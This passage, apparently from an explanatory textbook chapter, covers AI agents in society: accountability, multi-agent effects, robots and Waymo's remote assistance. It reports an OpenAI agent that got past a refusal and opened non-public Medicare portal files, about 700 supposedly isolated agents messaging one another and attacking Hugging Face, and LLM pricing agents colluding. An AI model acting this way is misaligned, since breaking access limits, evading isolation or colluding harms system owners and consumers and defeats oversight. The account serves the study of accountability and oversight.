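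After the portal refused it some information, the agent got past the restrictions and opened non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had authorised this. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent was an internal one and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

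OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo, however, lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describes the impact as relatively minor in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

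Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, a search OpenAI began after a large group of its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI waited another 29 days before e-mailing Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, but it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

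The prime minister said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". In the agent's cycle, the refusal was a tool result like any other, and the model generated another attempt when it could have reported that the data weren't available. A person who met the same refusal might have asked a supervisor what to do. But the refusal went only to the agent, so nobody could intervene until someone read the records.

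Records of what agents do can exist without anyone watching them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's wider review uses AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at what the company says is a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. The portal's owner was no better placed to notice the breach, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail.

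### Who is answerable when nobody chose the act

As far as the published accounts show, no one at OpenAI chose to open the Medicare files. But the company chose to run the agent on the open internet without its usual safeguards and without a check that would have caught the breach at once. People can be held responsible for choices like these even if they didn't foresee the particular act, which fits Floridi and Sanders' view that blame stays with people.

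How much OpenAI should have foreseen in June is debatable. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and Kwon described the situation as new. The delay in August and September is easier to judge, because by then people at the company knew about the breach. Kwon said they had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but accepted that they should have notified them sooner, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately.

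The Medicare case is also simpler than most, since one company built the model, set the task and ran the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call it a "many-hands problem" when different organisations do these things. In the example of Ana's van, one company trained the model, another built the agent around it, and Ana gave the agent the payment card. If the insurer refuses a claim because the form gave half the true distance, the company that built the agent may have no access to the model's training, and the company that trained the model may never have seen the form.

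One answer is that whoever delegates should bear the loss, because that person gains from the agent's work and decides how much authority to give it. That rule gives Ana a reason to set limits and check the form. But the model's developer can test it on thousands of old policies to see whether it tends to misread them, and Ana can't. If she bears the whole loss, the companies best placed to fix the fault have less reason to do so.

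Her share of the responsibility should also depend on the arrangement she used. If she approved a form that clearly stated 10,000 kilometres, she had a chance to correct the figure. If the agent submitted the form within limits she had set, she never saw the figure, so it is fairer to judge her by whether those limits were sensible when she set them.

Australian lawmakers may take a similar approach to companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, though it didn't publish the review's findings. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, and another concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors could use such an offence to hold a company responsible for inadequate precautions without having to find a person who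 chose the break-in.

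## What happens when AI systems interact with one another and with groups of people

The agent that opened the Medicare files was working alone. When several AI systems interact with one another or with a group of people, they can produce results that none of them would have produced separately. Testing each system by itself may not reveal problems that arise from these interactions.

### Three ways machines change a group

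*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways machines change what a group does. Machines behave differently from people, people treat machines differently from how they treat other people, and the presence of machines changes how people treat one another.

Suppose the eight people in Ana's company book its van through a shared calendar, and Ana has an AI agent make her bookings. The agent reserves the best hours within a second of their release, so booking patterns change even if nobody knows about it. Once her colleagues find out, Hal may take a slot from the agent without the apology he would have given Ana. If the agent also settles clashes between the others, Ben and Cara may stop doing each other favours over the van. They may then find it harder to settle a clash themselves when the agent isn't working.

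Machines also deal with each other, which adds a kind of link that a group of people doesn't have.

### What is different about links between machines

Two programs that each respond in ten milliseconds can exchange 100 messages in the second a person needs to notice something wrong. This speed can do harm only if messages are wrong, because it leaves no time to correct them.

Machines are also more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten investors each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a rumour for a crisis and selling their shares. The chance that all ten sell is one in ten billion if they judge independently, but one in ten if they all use the same program. Real trading algorithms fall somewhere in between. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, the algorithms react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades are more closely correlated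 than those of people.

Influence between machines can also run in a circle. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on how fruit flies develop. He worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each time both programs had updated, the prices were therefore

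$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

times what they had been. At that rate, 52 rounds are enough to take a price from 100 dollars to more than 23 million. The dearer copy reached 23.7 million dollars before the prices dropped back to an ordinary level. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

All three effects played a part in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest that afternoon, and it regained most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes.

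After a joint investigation, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings rose by only about 200. The trading volume looked like demand, although much of it was the same contracts changing hands. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

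An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped this cycle, and prices began to recover. Some people dispute the regulators' account of the cause, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that high-frequency algorithms didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

The same algorithms usually make trading cheaper and reduce short-term swings in price. A ban would remove these benefits too, so some reformers have instead proposed slowing the market by processing trades in batches at fixed intervals. Traders would then gain little by reacting a millisecond sooner.

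### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A crash is obvious, but people may not notice when programs keep prices steadily too high. Suppose two shops pay 300 euros for each camera of the same model and together sell 100 a week. If both charge 400 euros, each sells 50 and makes a profit of 5,000 euros. A shop that cuts its price to 360 euros sells all 100 and makes 6,000. If its competitor matches the cut a week later, each makes 3,000. The first shop gains 1,000 euros in the first week, then makes 2,000 less than it originally did every week until prices rise again.

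In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given what both sellers charged last time. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. It then uses the profit it made to adjust its estimate for the price it chose.

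In simulated markets with two sellers, the pricing programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over several rounds. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to avoid competition.

Earlier pricing algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices above the competitive level, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in simulated markets, and prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed protecting profitability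 than when they pointed out that lower prices bring more sales. A shop owner could easily write the first instruction without meaning to collude.

Simulated markets have few sellers and steady demand, which makes them simpler than real ones. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which Q-learning programs were often better than people at keeping prices high in small markets. They also cite studies of petrol stations and online shops that support this. Competition cases usually depend on finding an agreement between companies, but pricing programs may keep prices high without one.

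### Groups of AI agents

Language-model agents can also develop shared habits. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents met repeatedly, always in pairs, and each pair tried to choose the same name. The whole population settled on one name. A strong shared preference could develop even when individual agents had no preference between the names.

A small asymmetry in how agents respond to one another could produce this result. Suppose each agent is equally likely to start with name A or name B, so a test of opening choices would find no bias. When two agents disagree, the one using B switches with a probability of 60 per cent, and the one using A switches with a probability of 40 per cent. Each disagreement starts with one agent using A and ends with an average of 1.2 using it. After enough disagreements, nearly every agent uses A.

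In experiments with people, a committed minority of about a quarter of the group can overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities can also do this among language-model agents. An operator can copy an agent in seconds, so such a minority may be much easier to assemble among agents than among people.

Studies disagree about whether agents reason better in groups. In one that Hemmatian and colleagues cite, agents that exchanged opinions tended to converge on the accurate answer. In others, further rounds of debate made a group confident in a wrong answer, and agents dropped correct answers to match the majority. Networks with a moderate number of links did best, because agents with too few can't pool what they know, and in a dense network every error reaches everyone. Hemmatian and colleagues think improving individual models does little to remove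 such failures. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary factual errors, since a better model passes on fewer mistakes, but it fits the naming experiment well.

A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and caused damage. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

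The attack was over in three days, but a person spending ten seconds on each of those messages and files would have needed eight days without sleep to get through them.

### How slightly random bots helped people coordinate

Machines can also help a group escape a deadlock. For *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game. Each game used a network of 20 positions, and each player had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and the group had five minutes to remove every clash.

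Such groups often get stuck because a player who has no clash with any neighbour sees no reason to change, even if that player's colour prevents a solution two steps away. In some games, the researchers put bots in three of the positions. The most successful bots held well-connected positions and chose a colour at random 10 per cent of the time. They cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent, from about 232 seconds to 103. Their random moves created new clashes, which made neighbours try colours they would not otherwise have tried. Clashes became less common even between people who had no direct link to a bot.

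The bots helped most when the problem was hard, even when people knew they were playing with machines. Bots that imitate people can work less well. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a game in which players had to form groups and the bots had learned from human behaviour. Those bots adapted slowly, and the mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups.

### When people know that their partner is a bot

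Players in the colouring game had no reason to exploit a partner. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues that used the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

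The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot whose learning algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long refusals. The researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told others the opposite. This design separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of participants' beliefs about what the partner was.

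Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with people. The bots' advantage came mostly from later rounds, because cooperation between people declined while bots kept it steady. Telling participants that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to eliminate the bots' advantage. The researchers also told a further group of 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but the added advice made no difference.

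The bot also changed its behaviour, adjusting its target payoff to what it had been earning. The target fell furthest when people knew they were playing with a bot, and a lower target made the algorithm less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People's distrust therefore made the bot a somewhat worse partner, creating a small feedback loop.

Hiding the bot's identity would restore the advantage, but it would deceive people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy allowing this.

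Later studies have mostly found the same reluctance. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, call it the machine penalty and report that people also feel less guilt about exploiting a machine. But a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues found that rewards and punishments can reduce the penalty, which suggests that people respond to the consequences of their behaviour even where they feel no obligation.

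Bots that always cooperate have had mixed results in larger groups. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe one experiment in which a few hidden bots raised cooperation when they were spread widely through the network, and others in which cooperative bots had little or no effect. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a more effective approach, in which some bots intervened in people's choice of partners. In this study of 1,024 people in 64 networks, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, although it usually declines in such games.

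A system that influences who deals with whom can change a group more than any ordinary member could. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that a badly defined aim for such a system harms the whole network. In Ana's company, an agent that assigns shifts might separate two colleagues who quarrel, but it might also separate two who were planning to ask for a rise together.

### Driving assistance and reciprocity

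*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) examines machines that assist people dealing with each other, unlike the bot in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, which was itself the partner. In the study, 150 pairs of participants remotely drove small robotic vehicles. Each driver did best by going straight while the other gave way, but the two would collide if neither gave way. The pairs met repeatedly, so they could learn to take turns.

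Some vehicles braked automatically to avoid a collision, and others automatically steered out of the way. Automatic braking made people give way more often. With automatic steering, drivers never developed turn-taking, and they continued to put their own interests first after the researchers switched it off. Letting people send messages didn't help, because those with automatic steering rarely sent them.

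With automatic braking, the drivers still had to settle who would go first, but automatic steering settled it for them. The steering system could therefore have passed a test that counted only collisions without anyone noticing its effect on the drivers. The result may not apply to motorways, where two drivers rarely meet more than once. It seems more relevant to colleagues who share a van or a meeting room every week.

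Bots can also affect how people treat each other even when they take only a small part in the conversation. Tsvetkova and colleagues summarise a study of Twitter during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, in which 76 per cent of interactions were between people. The bots directed inflammatory messages at well-connected users, who could spread them much further than the bots could.

### Whether mixed groups perform better

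Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Combining people and AI improved performance more on tasks that involved creating content and reduced it on tasks that involved making decisions. Most such evidence concerns one person working with one system, so it can't establish how larger groups perform.

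A group can also become weaker as it gets better at its task. On Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with scientific research, people and algorithms together found candidate supernovae in telescope images more effectively than either did alone, but fewer volunteers stayed on. If too many leave, there won't be enough people to work alongside the algorithms and provide new examples for training them.

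### Where people stand in the network

A person can occupy several positions in a network of AI agents. Suppose three agents handle 200 letters a day from Ana's customers. One reads the letters, another looks up the orders and a third writes the replies.

As a gatekeeper, Gita controls what passes in and out of the agents' part of the network. She can keep a customer's medical details from the agents and hold back any reply. If she spends two minutes on each reply, 200 replies take her nearly seven hours, so the company can send only as many as she has time to release.

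As a supervisor, she lets the replies go and reads a random sample of 20 each day. If 5 per cent of all replies contain a mistake, the chance that her sample includes at least one is about

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the agents handled 2,000 letters a day, the same sample would be almost as likely to reveal the problem, but about 100 faulty replies would go out daily instead of ten.

Gita could also receive only the hard cases, perhaps the ten letters on which the agents report the least confidence. She then has time to read each one properly, but she never sees the mistakes the agents made confidently. Her work also becomes harder because she no longer gets the routine letters.

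Hemmatian and colleagues argue that a network works less well when a person's position in it doesn't match the network's main weakness. A gatekeeper can keep out harmful material but slows everything down, while a supervisor can catch errors but doesn't shorten a queue. They present much of this as untested conjecture. The positions can be combined, so Gita could take the hard cases and still sample the confident replies. How well she does either depends on the limits of human attention.

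### Speed and redundancy

Repeating and checking messages slows a network down. If an agent repeats each of Ana's orders back to her before acting, she can catch more of its mistakes, but every order has to wait for her answer.

Hemmatian and colleagues report that AI agents can often cut much of the communication between them with little loss. Communication between a person and an AI system is different, because people leave out details that a colleague would know, and an AI system can invent details to fill the gap. They argue that repetition here often keeps a group accurate, even though it looks wasteful. They also suggest checkpoints where fast groups of agents must wait for people, because the agents may otherwise agree on an answer before the people have begun to consider the alternatives.

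A network also needs different ways of doing the same job. Wikipedia relies on a program called ClueBot NG to remove vandalism within moments. When it stopped working for a time, vandalism stayed up longer than usual but was eventually removed. Other bots, editors with software tools and people working by hand were already checking articles. If Wikipedia had dropped all of them because ClueBot NG was faster, it would have had no backup.

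### A theorem about shared responsibility

When people and machines keep responding to one another, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that beyond a certain point nobody can divide the responsibility among individual members of the group.

The proposed way of dividing responsibility among a group's members has four requirements. Only members who helped to cause an outcome can bear responsibility for it. No member's share can exceed their ability to foresee the outcome. At least one member must have more than a trivial share, and the shares must add up to 100 per cent.

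The theorem concerns loops that include both people and AI systems. If an AI system drafts a policy and an official reviews it and decides, the process is a one-way chain. It becomes a loop if the system also observes the official's response and adapts to it before the decision is final. Each AI system in the loop gets an autonomy score, which is the product of two fractions, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's.

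Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest such score in the loop and $n$ the number of members, counting both people and machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. The shares can therefore add up to 100 per cent only if

$$n(1-\Lambda) \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \Lambda \le 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

They call this limit the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten, so a short loop reaches it at a lower level of autonomy. (One sentence in the paper implies the reverse, but the formula and the paper's own figures are clear.)

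In one invented example, a doctor works in a loop with a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender. The lower of the two scores is 0.175, so each member can bear up to 82.5 per cent of the responsibility, and together the three can easily cover all of it. In a trading system with a loop of three and a score of 0.621, the maximum shares add up to 113.7 per cent. If the score rises to 0.7, they add up to only 90 per cent, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Audits can't remove this gap unless they also reduce the systems' autonomy.

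The theorem allows machines to bear responsibility, which limits its use for keeping people answerable, since a court can't fine a trading program. In the trading loop of three, each member can bear at most 37.9 per cent of the responsibility. Even if two of the three are people, at least 24 per cent has to fall on software, although the system is on the safe side of the limit.

The rule about foresight is also stricter than ordinary ideas of blame. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone. Taken literally, the rule would limit his share of responsibility to 1 per cent, and the requirements would fail even in a case with no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that the contributors' combined foresight is at least 100 per cent. Their claim that one-way chains always allow a full division of responsibility depends on that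 assumption.

Other assumptions fit some organisations better than others. The theorem requires feedback to die down and settle at a single result, which excludes runaway loops like the one between the two booksellers. It also treats the network as fixed during a decision, but agents can start other agents mid-task. The researchers checked their formulas against 3,000 randomly generated networks and found that they agreed. They acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency, and nobody has yet measured the scores in a working organisation.

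Organisations also have options that the four requirements rule out. Courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for all of a harm that can't be divided, and a company, like Ana's bank, can be held responsible as a single body. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that the impossibility disappears if the requirement is only that the group caused the outcome collectively.

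They advise stopping AI systems from adapting to a reviewer's responses while a decision is still open. If Ana corrects a reply drafted by her refund agent and the letter goes out, that decision is a one-way chain. If the agent also learns from her corrections overnight, the same arrangement becomes a loop over a month. Whether the arrangement counts as a loop therefore depends partly on the period an inspector examines.

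## How robots and vehicles turn information into physical action

The agents that answer Ana's letters can only send messages, so Gita can stop many of their mistakes by holding back a reply. Suppose the company also buys a robot arm to unload boxes from Finn's van. Once the arm has dropped a box, it is too late for anyone to stop the mistake.

### From camera to motor and back

Cameras film the open van, while sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint. A learned model takes the images, the angles and an instruction such as "put the boxes on the shelf", and produces a short series of target positions for the joints. A motor controller compares each target with the measured angle and adjusts the current to reduce the difference. As the arm moves the box, the next image goes back into the model. This is a feedback loop like a thermostat's, except that the model keeps changing the target.

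The arm also supplies data to the rest of the network. Its force sensors can weigh each box, so a program could use the readings to correct the company's stock database. Errors in the database can also affect the arm. If the database lists a 20-kilogram box as weighing 2 kilograms, the arm may grip it too weakly and drop it on Finn's foot.

Developers often train such models on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and can later add recordings of the robots acting on their own. This creates a feedback loop with the same gap in its data as the bank's lending records. For example, if an arm never lifts a box by its handle, its recordings won't show whether the handle would hold.

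### Slow planning and fast movement

A model large enough to interpret a wide range of instructions is usually too slow to steer a moving hand. Helix, a model that the American humanoid robot maker Figure described in February 2025, therefore has two parts. The larger has 7 billion parameters and interprets images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second. The smaller has 80 million parameters and turns the result into joint movements 200 times a second. A hand moving at one metre a second travels about 12 centimetres between outputs of the larger part, but 5 millimetres between outputs of the smaller one. In January 2026 Figure added a third part, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

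Ana can influence the slow part because it takes instructions in words. But it passes its result to the fast part as a list of numbers that no supervisor can read, and nobody could approve 200 movements a second anyway. She can still limit the arm's speed and force, or fence off the area around it.

The reliability of these robots outside demonstrations depends heavily on the setting. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory over about 11 months. The company aimed to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly, which would still allow almost 900 errors in 90,000. The robots did one task at a fixed station, with parts that were always the same.

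Homes are harder for robots to work in. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data. It could clean up kitchens and bedrooms, but the company acknowledged that it didn't always succeed on the first attempt. A later model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are the companies' own results, and robots have probably improved since. The results are much stronger evidence for trusting a robot with a narrow, rehearsed job than with a whole household.

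### Why a remote driver can't brake in time

A car moving at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during a delay of $t$ seconds, before the brakes act. If it then slows at a constant rate $a$, its total stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) that brakes at 7.5 metres a second squared needs 15 metres to stop once braking begins. If its onboard computer takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels 3 metres before it starts braking, for a total of 18 metres.

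A person could instead drive the car from another country. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. A picture would take a quarter of a second to reach the driver, and the command to brake would take another quarter to return. If the driver needs a second to react, the total delay is 1.5 seconds and the car travels 37.5 metres before it stops. The first car would stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, but the second would not.

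A faster connection would help only a little, because most of the delay is the driver's reaction time. Even with no transmission delay, the car would need 30 metres to stop. Lowering the speed shortens the stopping distance much more, as the table shows for the same braking rate.

| Delay | 54 km/h | 16 km/h (10 mph) | 3 km/h (2 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18.0 m | 2.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.0 second | 30.0 m | 5.8 m | 0.9 m |
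| 1.5 seconds | 37.5 m | 8.0 m | 1.4 m |

Companies limit remote driving accordingly. Seven of them wrote to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026, and only Tesla described remote driving as part of its service. Tesla called it a last resort for moving a stuck car, with a maximum speed of 10 miles an hour. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had used it only in training.

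People therefore control fast driving mostly in advance. Engineers decide how hard a car brakes and how much space it leaves, and the company decides which streets the car uses and in what weather. While the car is on the road, people can help with questions that can wait several seconds.

### What remote assistants do

When a lorry blocks a Waymo taxi's lane and the only way past crosses a solid line, the car's software can ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant looks at the camera images and suggests a path. The software then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can delay or reject it. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Assistants don't watch particular cars. They usually answer in seconds, then return to a pool and receive the next request from any vehicle. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves most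 of its questions before an assistant answers.

In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half worked in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on this help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its software drives. This is partly right, since a cautious car might often request help it doesn't need. But a city planning for an emergency needs the number to estimate how many cars might be waiting at once.

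The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office points to a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a human assistant gave it incorrect information. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined the case. A car that can reject advice may still fail to recognise when advice is bad. The case also shows that human decisions can be unsafe even when they don't require fast reactions.

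### How many assistants a fleet needs

If each of 1,000 vehicles needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, the assistants have 30,000 seconds of work to do in every 3,600 seconds. That would keep

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1 \times 30}{3{,}600} \approx 8.3$$

people busy all the time, or about 8. At ten requests an hour, the same fleet would need about 83.

A company that staffs for these averages will leave cars waiting in the road when requests arrive close together. If requests come at random and the time needed to answer them varies around 30 seconds, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine assistants and about a second and a half with 12.

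Even a large reserve of assistants can fail when one event affects all the cars at once. If every request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour. Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each send ten requests an hour, for a total of 10,000. The backlog would grow by 1,600 an hour, and a car that sent a request after the first hour would wait more than 11 minutes, even if the assistants served no other city.

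### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in traffic for answers.

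SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled. The Voice of San Francisco instead reports almost 1,600 stoppages. SFCTA's figure probably includes some cars more than once, since 1,500 separate vehicles would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

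The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Other explanations were possible at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have lost contact with the assistants or rejected all their proposals, or that the system for sorting requests might have made the delays worse. Waymo's account best fits a backlog, but doesn't rule out that these other problems contributed. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its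 cars had obstructed traffic or when it would add enough capacity.

Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. A trapped car can also send more requests, which lengthens the queue that left it stuck.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. During the power cut, they required a person's involvement just when cars faced the same decision at thousands of intersections. The company later updated the whole fleet with information about outages so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but a person will check fewer crossings.

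San Francisco's emergency and fire departments proposed a different form of control. They would send notices of areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from an emergency without anyone telephoning. Each notice would need only one decision for a whole district, whereas an assistant has to deal with each car. Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to the proposal at the hearing.

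Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless vehicle safety, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks at the same time, and adding remote assistants would help little if the cars couldn't contact them.

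### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The rate was 95 per cent lower for crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93 per cent lower for crashes that injured pedestrians. Crash statistics don't include other incidents, such as a stalled car delaying an ambulance.

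Waymo counts all the crashes, regardless of fault, that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It takes the rate for human drivers from police records in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

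The 95 per cent figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. A count that small can be misleading, but the gap is wide. If Waymo had been in nine such crashes, its rate would still have been about 84 per cent below the human one.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives independent support. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 736 that described separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22 per cent met this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

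IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction for San Francisco, but it counts only crashes with injuries, covers later years and uses a different human benchmark. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often overall, but how much less depends a good deal on the method.

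Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on the mileage Waymo chooses to publish. Other companies don't publish enough for anyone to calculate comparable rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves safety claims without a common yardstick. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every description by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow.

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says Waymo's cars must drive a billion miles before anyone can draw conclusions about deaths in particular. The arithmetic supports him. The article gives 36,640 road deaths in the United States in a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, too few to show a difference between Waymo and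 human drivers unless it was very large.

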